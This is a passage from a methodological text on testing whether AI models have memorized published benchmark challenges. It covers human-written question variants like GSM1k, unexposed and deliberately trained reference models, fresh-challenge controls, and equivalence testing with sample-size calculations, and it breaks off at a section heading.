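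The writers saw three GSM8K questions at a time and produced new ones of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. The researchers specified the number of solution steps in each request so that the mix of short and long problems would match the original set. They counted steps from calculation marks in the GSM8K solutions, and acknowledged that this was only a rough guide to difficulty.

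The researchers began with 2,108 questions. After a first review, other people solved each question without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. That left 1,419 questions, and a final quality audit left 1,375. The new answers still tended to be slightly larger than the old ones, so the team removed another 170 questions to bring the two distributions closer. The larger totals in GSM-Symbolic's template about the child's toys show why that step was worthwhile.

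#### Could people tell them apart?

The first test checked whether the new questions looked different from the originals. Nineteen people who had not helped write the questions saw sets of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking out the new one. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They would get about the same result if they recognized the new question 2% of the time and guessed otherwise, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

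An evaluator could run the same test with challenges by mixing one variant with four originals from the same competition. This would be a good way to catch an unusual writing style or obviously artificial code, but challenges that look alike can still differ in difficulty.

#### Could people solve them equally fast?

For the second test, 14 people who had not written any questions solved as many GSM8K problems as they could in 15 minutes, with a reward based on the number solved. The researchers repeated the procedure with GSM1k. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems (standard deviation 0.93) and 4.36 GSM1k problems (standard deviation 1.11). Zhang, Da and colleagues concluded that GSM1k was comparable in difficulty to GSM8K and perhaps slightly easier.

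The paper does not say whether the same 14 people did both sets. If they were two independent groups, the uncertainty in the difference is

**√(0.93²/14 + 1.11²/14) ≈ 0.39 problems**

The difference is 0.29. Its 90% interval, which extends about 1.7 times the uncertainty in each direction, runs from 0.37 fewer problems to 0.95 more, or from about 9% fewer to 23% more than the average of 4.07. The new problems are therefore unlikely to have been much harder, but a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

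If the same people did both sets, the interval might be narrower, because each person's general speed would cancel out, but calculating it would require their individual scores. Practice could then skew the comparison, since anyone who did GSM8K first would have had 15 minutes to warm up. The sample of problems is also small. Fourteen people averaging 4.36 problems each produced about 61 solutions, which cover at most about 5% of the new set.

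Counting solved problems in a fixed time avoids unfinished attempts, and it works when each problem takes a few minutes. It would be useless for a challenge that takes an hour, because nearly everyone would score zero or one.

#### What the models did

The researchers also ran two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. Among newer models, the largest drop on GSM1k was about 8 points, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K questions tended to drop more, which suggests that memorization explains part of the drop.

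The human timings alone could not have justified that conclusion. They measure speed, while the models' scores measure accuracy, and there is no simple way to convert a 9% difference in speed into points of accuracy. A stronger argument is that a harder test should have lowered most models' scores, yet many hardly changed. Even that is not conclusive, since a slightly harder test may lower weak models' scores without affecting strong ones.

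GSM1k also had the advantage of needing to match GSM8K only on average, so a question that came out too hard could balance one that came out too easy. When there is only one modified challenge, such as a variant of Dynastic, nothing balances a mistake like leaving out the emperor.

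## Checking with models whose exposure is known

Because the claim is about AI agents, the evaluator also needs to run some. The model suspected of memorization is unsuitable, because a fall in its solve rate could come from either added difficulty or lost recall. Attributing the fall to either cause would be circular, because it would assume that the other was absent. An evaluator who attributed it to difficulty might also make the variant easier until the model scored the same on both versions, which would hide any memorization.

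Using many models doesn't fix this if they could all have seen the original. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) used 20 reference models to correct for difficulty. They ran these models on a published test set and a similar new one, fitted a curve relating the two scores, and used it to predict a suspect model's score on the published set from its score on the new one. In their illustration, a model with 60% on the new set should get 37% on the published set, so an actual score of 72% means 35 points of contamination. But if all the reference models had memorized the published set to a similar degree, their memorization would look like a difference in difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues couldn't guarantee that their reference models were clean, though they point out that contaminated ones make the method miss contamination, not report it falsely.

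*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes estimating difficulty only from models that are older than the test or have verified training data. An evaluator can also control a model's exposure directly or measure the effect of the same perturbation on challenges no model could have memorized.

### Models trained before the original was public

A model can't have memorized a challenge published after its training ended. If such a model solves Dynastic about as often as the variant, over enough attempts to rule out luck, the two are about equally hard for that model. Zhang, Da and colleagues used this idea when they tested two models older than GSM8K on both GSM8K and GSM1k.

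The evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's statement of when the training data ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) provides some evidence that the stated cutoff is accurate for one model, GPT-4o. It looked for the date at which GPT-4o's advantage on older programming problems dropped most, relative to other models, and found no larger drop more than a month from the documented cutoff. But many evaluations include no unexposed model. For example, Lee and colleagues used NYU-CTF challenges from 2017 to 2023, and the stated cutoffs of their three models run from April 2024 to early 2025.

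Open training data allows a more direct check. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) included OLMo-2 in a contamination audit partly because anyone can inspect its training data. Searching that data only for a challenge's title and flag could miss rewritten versions. *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training models only on rewritten versions of test problems still inflated their scores on the originals. For Dynastic, the evaluator should also search for the function names, descriptions of the shifting rule, and synthetic transcripts like those that Zhuo and colleagues made from write-ups.

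#### Too weak to be useful

The bigger problem in security is that unexposed models may be too weak to solve either version. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, most models scored below 25% on Cybench until late 2024, while the best score had reached 82% by November 2025. On the hard challenges in Irregular's private set, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year. Some newer open models are also weak. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four models, none of which solved more than 27% of Cybench even with ten attempts per challenge.

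Even scores slightly above zero can hide a difference in difficulty, which is easiest to see on the log-odds scale. For a solve rate *p*, the log-odds are

**ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))**

A common assumption is that a given obstacle lowers every solver's log-odds of success by the same amount. If that amount is 1, a solver with a 50% success rate falls to 27%, and one with a 2% success rate falls to 0.7%. The evaluator would need well over a thousand attempts on each version of the challenge to reliably detect the drop from 2% to 0.7%.

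Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found the same shortage outside security when they tried to compare models that could have seen a test with clean models, which couldn't have. In a set of 12 models and 11 tests, nine tests had no clean model. A larger set of 69 models had only a few clean ones, all old and weak. On GSM8K, the apparent effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the questions. They got a stable result only for a test released near the middle of the range of the models' cutoff dates, which meant that the exposed and unexposed groups overlapped in ability.

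Running the same old model on both versions avoids comparing strong models with weak ones, but the model still has to succeed sometimes. The evaluator can give the model modern agent software and a larger budget, or the same partial guidance on both versions, although guidance leaves part of the challenge untested. Easy challenges like Dynastic are the best candidates. For a hard challenge from 2024, there may be no suitable model, and it's better to report that than to present two scores near zero as evidence that the versions are equally hard.

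### A copy trained on the solution

Instead of searching for an unexposed model, the evaluator can take an open model and train two copies. One copy studies write-ups that include the solution to the original, and the other studies the same amount of similar material without it. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026 as likely leaders in hacking among open-weight models, so reasonably capable candidates exist. Here are some invented results:

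| Training | Original | Variant | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other write-ups only | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Write-up of the original included | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

The first copy's score fell by 8 points, which is the added difficulty of the variant. The second copy's score fell by 25 points, and the other 17 are the lost recall. But the write-up had raised the score on the original by 35 points, so about half of its benefit remained on the variant. This experiment can therefore measure both how difficult the variant is and how well it blocks recall.

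#### What can go wrong in training

The copy without the solution is a good control only if the model hadn't seen the original before the experiment. Xiao and Cheng measured the effect of such exposure using results from Llama-2 models that Dekoninck and colleagues had deliberately trained on test questions. They compared how far each model's score fell on reworded questions with how far its base model's score fell. The trained models' scores fell about 6 points further after one pass through the test questions and 19 points further under the default training. For models trained only on legitimate practice questions, the extra fall was close to zero.

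On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, even the base models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Xiao and Cheng attribute this to added difficulty, and warn that ignoring it would make contamination look widespread. That is probably right, but the base models are "clean" only in the sense that nobody deliberately trained them on the test. Llama-2 is newer than HellaSwag, so its training data could have included the test. If it did, some of the 21-point drop would be due to the rewording making memorized answers harder to recall.

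Training can also damage a model's general ability. When Opoku and Banahene trained small models on leaked mathematics questions, one model did nine points worse on questions outside the training set, and another did 34 points worse. Comparing a trained copy with the original model would mix this damage with the effect of memorization. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of machine translation, used pairs of training runs, one with test material and one without. The runs in each pair shared the early part of training, which made them more comparable and cut the total computation for training by 53.6%.

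The exposed copy also has to learn the solution in a form it can use. Opoku and Banahene trained a model on multiple-choice questions followed by the letter of the answer, but their scoring program compared the full text of the options. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. When they replaced the letter with the text of the correct option, accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 49 points relative to other questions. Similarly, a model trained on a Dynastic write-up might recite it in conversation but fail to use it as an agent. The evaluator should confirm that the exposed copy does better on the original before drawing conclusions from the variant.

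#### How much recall survives a rewording

Opoku and Banahene's main experiment gives an idea of how much memorization a comparison with a variant can miss. They trained four models, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 questions from GSM8K, and repeated the training four times per model. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, compared with questions left out of training. Comparing the leaked wording with the rewordings therefore shows only 6 points of the 25-point gain. For one model, the leak helped slightly more on the rewordings than on the original questions.

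They estimate that 76% of the benefit survived rewording, with a 95% interval of 50% to 113%. The models were small, the leak was concentrated, and the rewordings kept the numbers and the answer. A security variant with a new flag should block more recall than these rewordings did, but a model may still succeed with a method it remembers. Equal scores on two equally hard versions are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized the original.

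#### A historical example: seven ways to ask for a sum

Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, showed how differences in difficulty can obscure exposure. Their design is still useful, although the model they tested, Llama-2 7B, is long out of date. They generated 1,000 pairs of numbers and wrote each addition problem in seven ways. Before any deliberate training, the model did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

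They then trained the model on 700 of the pairs, each in one of the seven phrasings, and kept the other 300 unseen. For problems with 5, 6, 7 or 11 digits in total, the model scored higher on unseen pairs in some phrasings than on training pairs in others. An evaluator who compared an easy phrasing of a new problem with a hard phrasing of a memorized one could miss the contamination.

The differences before training are more convincing than the overlap afterwards. The first test used 1,000 problems for each phrasing, but the second used only 30 unseen problems for each phrasing at each length. At 80% accuracy, 30 problems give a margin of error of about 14 points, and with so many phrasings and lengths, some overlap could easily be due to chance.

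#### A variant that came out easier

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, tested a perturbation for questions about images on models they had deliberately contaminated through training. An image generator changed part of each picture, such as the number on a speed limit sign, so that a different answer became correct. The method assumes that the new question is about as hard as the original or easier, so an uncontaminated model will do at least as well on it.

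The results support the claim that the variants can be easier than the originals. On the MMStar test, the clean version of the model LLaVA scored 38% on the original questions and 69% on the variants. The variants' pictures may be easier to read. In one published pair, a traffic sign that is small and barely legible in the original is large and clear in the variant. After three passes of training on the original questions, a copy of the model scored 54% on the originals and 38% on the variants.

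Because the variants were easier, a fall in score is strong evidence of memorization. But a model could gain up to 31 points from memory without its score falling, and Park and colleagues' rule, which flags only a fall, would miss this. Comparing each model's change with the clean model's change would be more sensitive.

That comparison needs care too, because lost recall can be larger than the amount by which memory had inflated the original score. The clean model scored 31 points higher on the variants than on the original questions, and the contaminated copy scored 16 lower, a difference of about 48 points. Yet training on the test had raised the copy's score on the original questions by only 17. The other 31 points come from the contaminated copy scoring lower than the clean model on the variants, perhaps because it kept giving memorized answers. An agent could likewise waste its budget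 on an old script that no longer works.

### Fresh challenges as a control

If neither kind of model is available, the evaluator can still use the suspect model itself, provided there are some challenges it can't have memorized. The same perturbation goes on both the published and the fresh challenges. Any fall on the fresh ones must come from added difficulty or chance, and the evaluator subtracts it from the fall on the published ones. Here is an illustrative case:

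| Challenges | Originals | Variants | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 80% | 55% | 25 | 1.19 |
| Fresh | 60% | 45% | 15 | 0.61 |
| Difference | | | 10 | 0.58 |

The evaluator estimates that memorization accounts for 10 of the 25 points, or about 0.58 on the log-odds scale. The evaluator might have attributed all 25 points to memorization without the fresh challenges.

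The log-odds figure can also be converted back to percentage points. If memory doesn't help on the published variants, the model's 55% there is its score without memory. Without the added difficulty of 0.61, that score would rise to about 69%, which is what the model would have scored on the published originals without memory. It actually scored 80%, so memory added about 11 points.

The two scales nearly agree here, but they won't always. Suppose the model's score falls from 95% to 85% on the published challenges and from 60% to 50% on the fresh ones. The difference between the two drops is zero in percentage points but about 0.8 in log-odds, because on the log-odds scale a 10-point drop from a very high score reflects a larger increase in difficulty. Neither scale is correct by definition, so the evaluator should choose one in advance and also report the other. The choice matters less if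 the model solves the fresh challenges about as often as the published ones.

#### The assumption behind the subtraction

The subtraction assumes that the perturbation makes both sets harder by the same amount, which can easily be false. If the published challenges supply readable Python and the fresh ones supply compiled programs without names, renaming functions will affect only the published set. The published challenges may also already use most of the token budget, so that a little extra reading causes many more failures. In the example, if the added difficulty alone lowers the score on the published challenges by 20 points instead of 15, memorization accounts for only 5 points.

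Opoku and Banahene quantify this uncertainty with a "transport radius", the largest amount by which the ordinary effect of a rewrite might differ between the two sets. Suppose that each fall in the example has a margin of error of 5 points, so the true falls are 20–30 and 10–20 points, and that the radius is 2 points. The lowest possible difference is then 20 − 20 − 2 = −2 points and the highest is 30 − 10 + 2 = 22, so the estimate of 10 points is compatible with no memorization.

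A radius of zero gives a narrower interval, but one that often misses the true value. In a simulation with 800 questions in each set and a true mismatch of 5 points, a nominally 95% interval contained the true value 44.5% of the time with a radius of zero and 93.1% of the time with a radius of 2.5 points.

The evaluator can test the assumption in several ways:

- Run an unexposed model on both sets. It should lose about the same amount on each, unless it is too weak to show a difference.
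- Compare the sets by category, code length, SOLVE components and the number of tokens that successful attempts use.
- Split the fresh challenges into two groups and subtract one group's fall from the other's. The answer should be close to zero. If it isn't, the perturbation's cost varies between challenges or the groups are too small.
- Repeat the subtraction within easy and hard challenges separately. When *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* separated problems by difficulty, the sign of contamination remained for GPT-4o but weakened for Claude.

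The same people or tools should make both sets of variants. The fresh originals should ideally come from ordinary challenge authors, because an evaluator who writes both versions of a fresh challenge may make them unusually alike. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) built a new version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and required the new questions to pass four statistical tests of whether they could have come from the same source as the old ones. Such tests can easily miss a real mismatch when there are few challenges.

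The small number of challenges is a serious obstacle. Opoku and Banahene simulated their own audit rule with 200 published questions and 60 fresh ones, and it detected a 10-point advantage only 5% of the time. With 800 published and 200 fresh questions, it still detected the advantage only 58% of the time. Cybench has 40 challenges. Repeating the attempts reduces the effect of luck on each challenge's result, but it can't show whether the perturbation would have affected other challenges in the same way.

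#### Live competitions

New competitions regularly supply new challenges. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to enter agents in these competitions without disrupting them. All the agents share one team account, but the software keeps each agent's progress separate, so one agent's success reveals nothing to the others. It passes only the first correct flag for each challenge to the competition. The researchers used it in five competitions in 2025, each with 16 to 55 challenges.

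An evaluator can't use a live challenge as a control right away, because they also need a variant and usually don't have the server's source code or a reference solution during the event. It may be easier to collect the code and solution afterwards and test a model whose training ended before the competition. The write-ups will be public by then, but an agent without internet access can't read them.

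Lee and colleagues also told agents working on NYU-CTF not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the challenge. The solve rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which they attribute largely to reduced recall. But the instruction might also have made the agents more cautious or discouraged them from using ordinary security knowledge. Giving the same instruction on live challenges, as a control, would have shown how much it lowers the solve rate when there is nothing to recall. The fall was also only 14 solves out of 360, which could plausibly be due to chance.

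The agents in the live competitions solved so few challenges that their scores had little room to fall. Newer models can solve so many that their scores have little room to rise. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed every task on 82.3% of the gradable programs in a new reverse-engineering test. Refusals on safety grounds were also frequent, and only 181 of the 262 programs were gradable. If a model refuses the published originals and their variants at different rates, the remaining attempts are not a fair comparison.

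#### Private suites

Irregular's private set, Atomic Tasks, consists of self-contained challenges that its experts design to avoid overlap with public ones. A private suite lets the evaluator prepare variants and solutions in advance and choose challenges of suitable difficulty. But it's expensive to build, and outsiders can't check how well it matches the published challenges. Testing a closed model also sends the challenges to its developer, so they remain unseen by later models only if the developer doesn't train on them.

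### When people and models disagree

Studies outside security give some idea of whether models and people find the same questions hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared students' exam results with the answers of 21 models. The correlation between the two rankings of difficulty ranged from 0.13 for medical questions to 0.39 for SAT mathematics, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Of the medical questions hardest for students, 70.4% were easy for nearly all the models. The low correlation is partly a ceiling effect, since models that answer almost everything correctly provide little information about which questions are harder.

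Other tests show the same pattern. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model results across 19 combinations of language and text-processing task. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that can interpret images, and found mostly small positive correlations across the questions within a task. People found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes than three-dimensional ones, while models did better with the three-dimensional ones. None of these studies compared two versions of the same challenge, where human and model results may agree better because most of the task is unchanged.

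A supposedly unexposed model might do 15 points worse on the variant of Dynastic than on the original, even though people solve both equally fast. The variant may be harder for models in a way that people don't notice, or the model may have seen the original. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) treats a task that agents solve more often than its features predict as a possible sign of familiarity, but a model that is unusually good at that kind of task could produce the same result.

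Fresh controls can help separate these explanations. If the model's score also drops by about 15 points when the evaluator makes the same change to similar fresh challenges, the change probably made the challenge harder, and the evaluator should revise the variant or allow for the difference. If the score on the fresh challenges drops by almost nothing, the evaluator should recheck whether the model was really unexposed.

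People may instead be slower on the variant while unexposed models do equally well on both versions. This could happen if people rely on the Roman emperor and agents go straight to the script. The slower human times don't refute a claim that the versions are equally hard for agents. But the models must have had room to do worse, and their transcripts should show that they solved both versions as intended. If they solved the variant by finding a leaked file, the human times were better evidence that it is harder.

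## Deciding whether the two versions are close enough

The evaluator now has results from people and unexposed models on both versions. Results for the two versions will almost never match exactly, so the evaluator still has to decide whether the difference is small enough to ignore.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the two versions were equally hard, and with few runs, hardly any result is surprising. Suppose an unexposed model solves the original in 16 of 20 runs and the variant in 13 of 20. The difference isn't significant (p is about 0.3), but the 90% interval for the added difficulty runs from −8 to 38 percentage points, so the variant could be anywhere from slightly easier than the original to far harder.

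The same caution applies to the 21 models whose scores on the original and GSM-Symbolic questions did not differ significantly in Ivanova and colleagues' analysis. One of them, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 88.0% on the 100 original questions and 82.1% on the new ones. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of half a percentage point to a loss of 12 points, so the result doesn't show that the model did equally well on both sets.

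This mistake is common. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) looked at 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a nonsignificant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed AI model performs as well as the full one, and none had stated a margin in advance.

### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the versions match. For a margin of 10 points, the evaluator runs two tests, each at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out the variant being at least 10 points harder, and the other checks whether they rule out its being at least 10 points easier. The versions count as equivalent only if the data rule out both.

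There is a simpler way to get the same answer, which is to check whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10. For solve rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ from *n* runs on each version, the interval is approximately

**(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.645 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)**

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end. A variant can't be both too hard and too easy, so a variant outside the margin still has only about a 5% chance of passing.

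Here are four possible results with a margin of 10 points:

| Added difficulty | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −5 to 7 | Equivalent |
| 5 points | 3 to 7 | Different, but equivalent |
| 6 points | −5 to 17 | Undecided |
| 15 points | 11 to 19 | Not equivalent |

The result in the second row occurs in practice, though it looks contradictory. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models solved logic puzzles in English and Korean, using a 10-point margin set in advance. All 12 models compared met that margin. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, on 2,400 puzzles in each language. By a rough calculation, the 90% interval for that gap is 2.6 to 7.4 points, so the Korean puzzles were harder for this model, but by less than the margin. An evaluator with a result like this should still allow for the 5-point gap when estimating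 memorization.

### Setting the margin

The margin should depend on how much memorization the evaluator hopes to detect. If the margin allows the two versions to differ by 10 points, a 10-point fall in the suspect model's solve rate could be due entirely to the modified version being harder, rather than to the model no longer being able to rely on recall.

Drug regulators face a similar problem when they compare a new drug with an existing one because giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the margin can never exceed the benefit of the existing drug, because a useless new drug could then pass. In its example, earlier trials of a heart attack drug showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% lower bound of 2.1. The regulators wanted the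 new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so they halved the lower bound and got a margin of 1.05 points.

An evaluator could do the same using copies of an open model trained with and without the solution. In the earlier invented example, the exposed copy lost 17 points of recall on the variant. If the 95% interval for that figure started at 12 points, the margin would be 6 points. The margin should be based on the lost recall, not on the 35 points that the write-up added on the original, because the comparison can't detect recall that still works on the variant.

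Some other ways of choosing a margin are too lenient. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* accepted four versions of a test as parallel because their response times differed by less than 0.6 standard deviations. For human solve times with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the natural-log scale, that margin would allow a variant that takes 62% longer than the original. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study has the power to detect. That would be a bad choice here because smaller studies would get wider margins.

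Reporting results for more than one margin can help readers with different needs draw their own conclusions, provided that the evaluator named the main margin before seeing the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, explained why, and also gave results for 5 and 7 points.

### How many people and runs

For solve times, it is best to set the margin as a ratio and work with logarithms, so that taking twice as long and taking half as long count as equally large differences. FDA does this for generic drugs. *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) gives standard limits of 80% and 125% for the ratio of average drug exposure, and the 90% interval must fit between them. These limits are equally far from 100% on the log scale because 80% is 1 ÷ 1.25.

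If a different group of people attempts each version, the number needed is

**n per group = 2σ²(z₀.₉₅ + z₀.₉₀)² ÷ Δ²**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of solve times, and Δ is the logarithm of the largest ratio the margin allows. The two z values come from the normal distribution. The first, 1.645, sets the significance level of each test at 5%. The second, 1.282, gives each test a 10% chance of failing when the versions are equally hard, so the study's power, the chance that both tests succeed, is 80%.

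This example uses an illustrative σ of 0.8. Some of the human solve times reported earlier had a standard deviation roughly equal to their mean, and a lognormal distribution in which the two are equal has a σ close to that, at 0.83. For a margin of 25%, Δ is ln 1.25, or 0.223, and the formula gives 2 × 0.64 × 8.56 ÷ 0.0498, which rounds up to 221.

| Margin | Allowed ratio of times | People per version |
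|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 to 1.25 | 221 |
| 50% | 0.67 to 1.50 | 67 |
| Factor of two | 0.50 to 2.00 | 23 |

Few evaluators will recruit 442 people for one challenge, so timing people can usually rule out only large differences. Smaller differences are easier to rule out with short tasks whose results vary less. The interval for GSM1k, from 9% fewer problems solved to 23% more, would have fallen within a 25% margin if the researchers had set one.

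For solve rates, 2*p*(1 − *p*) replaces 2σ², where *p* is the expected solve rate, and Δ is the margin as a proportion:

| Margin | Runs per version, solve rate near 80% | Runs per version, solve rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 69 | 108 |
| 10 points | 275 | 429 |
| 5 points | 1,097 | 1,713 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures assume that the true difference is zero. If the variant is really 5 points harder, 275 runs per version give only about a 40% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points.

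Sample-size formulas for equivalence testing can look alike but give different answers. Singh uses z₀.₈₀ in place of z₀.₉₀ and describes the result as 80% power. But equivalence requires passing two one-sided tests, and with z₀.₈₀ each has a 20% chance of failing when the true difference is zero, so the power is only about 60%. Reaching 80% power requires a sample nearly 40% larger.

The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance, since adding more until the confidence interval fits within the margin makes a false pass more likely. FDA's 2022 draft of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, which the agency finalized in May 2026, allows early stopping only under rules written before the study starts.

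#### Unfinished attempts and careless studies

The formula for solve times assumes that everyone finishes. If some people run out of time, the evaluator can fit a lognormal model that treats each unfinished attempt as an unknown time above the limit. The evaluator then compares the model's 90% interval for the ratio of typical times with the margin, as before. Unfinished attempts provide less information than finished ones, so the study needs more people.

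Entering the time limit as the solve time for unfinished attempts is a serious mistake because it can understate the difference between the versions. In the earlier example with nine people per version and a 100-minute limit, the variant took everyone 50% longer. If the evaluator enters 100 minutes for each unfinished attempt, the geometric mean time is only 29% higher on the variant.

In an equivalence test, an error that makes two groups look alike helps the researchers reach the conclusion they want, whereas in an ordinary study it usually hides the difference they hope to find. FDA's 2016 guidance warns about this. For example, a server that keeps crashing on both versions will bring their solve rates closer together.

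Two control comparisons can show whether the test is working. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists, and also includes cases with a known effect. An evaluator could compare two batches of runs on the original challenge, then compare the original with a version with a known obstacle, such as a large amount of inserted code. If that version also passes as equivalent, the test can't detect the differences that matter.

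### One challenge or a whole set

For one model and one challenge, 275 runs per version are 275 separate pieces of evidence. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise in a model's answers from noise in the choice of questions, and points out that only the first matters to someone interested in a specific set of questions. If an evaluator wants to claim that a type of perturbation is harmless in general, the choice of challenges matters too.

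Suppose a set has ten challenges with solve rates near 80%, and each version of each challenge gets 28 runs. Treating the 280 runs per version as independent gives a 90% margin of error of 5.6 points for the average difference. But if the true added difficulty varies between challenges with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is 10.7 points, so the set would fail a 10-point test even if the observed difference were zero. Unlimited runs on the same ten challenges would reduce the margin of error only to 8.7 points.

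The simplest remedy is to calculate one difference per challenge and treat the ten differences as the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the general approach clustered standard errors and found that they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on one reading test. Another option is to resample whole challenges many times, keeping all of each challenge's runs together.

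Comparing each variant with its own original also cancels most of the variation that comes from some challenges being much harder than others. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the average difference. Pairing individual runs within a single challenge doesn't help, because the third run on the original, for example, has no connection with the third run on the variant.

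#### When harder and easier variants cancel out

A set can be equivalent on average even if no single pair is. These are invented solve rates for an unexposed model:

| Challenge | Original | Variant | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| B | 70% | 85% | −15 |
| C | 60% | 75% | −15 |
| D | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 0 |

An evaluator could use this set to estimate average memorization, but not to conclude that a model had memorized challenge A. Even the average may be misleading for a different model. A stronger model might already solve the originals of B and C every time, so their easier variants couldn't raise its score. If the variants of A and D still lowered its score, its average score would fall even without memorization.

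Choi and colleagues' data may show two versions that match overall but differ on one type of puzzle. The model they used to set the difficulty of the puzzles scored 52.4% in English and 52.5% in Korean. But on the hard version of one number-guessing game, it scored 42% in Korean, while its English score was in the target range of 15–35%. That gap is at least 7 points, though some of it may be luck, since there were only 100 puzzles in each language.

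Singh found that many of the changes in answers between compressed models cancel out in the overall score. Two versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, but 9.1% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Counts like these can mislead evaluators of agents, because an agent that solves a challenge 80% of the time will get different results on two runs of the *same* version 32% of the time. Only repeated runs can show whether a particular variant is harder.

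To claim that every pair is equivalent, the evaluator has to test each one separately. With 275 runs per version and ten pairs that truly match, each pair has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that all ten pass is only 11%. Raising that to 80% takes about 500 runs per version of each challenge, or 10,000 in total. It is often more practical to claim only that the pairs are equivalent on average, report every pair's interval, and revise the variants that look worst.

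### When every run succeeds or every run fails

Many challenges are now too easy for solve rates to be useful. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16 teams solved every challenge at BSidesSF 2026, so solve speed decided the ties. Only one team had come close to solving everything the year before. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) argues that scoring challenges as solved or unsolved gives every team the same maximum score, and that leaderboards increasingly measure how many tokens a team can use.

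Suppose an unexposed model solves both versions in all 50 runs. The usual formula gives a zero-width interval for the difference in solve rates, which is too narrow because 50 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6% at 95% confidence. A more suitable interval would still fit inside a 10-point margin. The solve rates are close, but the variant could still take ten times as much work.

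The evaluator can compare the effort instead:

- Tokens measure how much the model reads and writes, including long files and failed ideas. Some models are wordier than others, so the comparison should be between the two versions for the same model.
- Tool calls count how often the agent acts. One call may run a single command or a long script, so a change in working style can look like a change in difficulty.
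- Time to solution also depends on the hardware and on how busy the model's servers are. Alternating runs on the two versions helps to even this out.

The formula for human solve times works for all three, with σ estimated from a pilot. If the logarithm of token use had a standard deviation of 0.5, a 25% margin would require 86 runs per version.

The evaluator should then measure memorization in tokens too. Suppose an unexposed model needs 1.2 times as many tokens to solve the variant as the original, and the suspect model needs twice as many. Dividing 2 by 1.2 leaves a factor of about 1.7, which could be because the suspect model can no longer recall the solution. There is no general way to convert this factor into percentage points of solve rate. The evaluator could instead cut the token budget until the model solves the original about half the time. The solve rate on the variant can then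 rise or fall, but it now measures whether the model can solve the challenge within the smaller budget.

If every run fails, the evaluator can't measure how much effort a successful solution takes. Choi and colleagues excluded three models from their comparison because they scored below 3% overall. One of them, Mi:dm-2.0, scored 0.8% in English and 1.0% in Korean on the matched puzzles, and would probably have met the 10-point margin however much the two languages differed in difficulty. For a hard challenge, the evaluator could compare how often agents reach an earlier milestone, such as finding the weakness, but this leaves the later steps untested.

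### Using uncertain evidence

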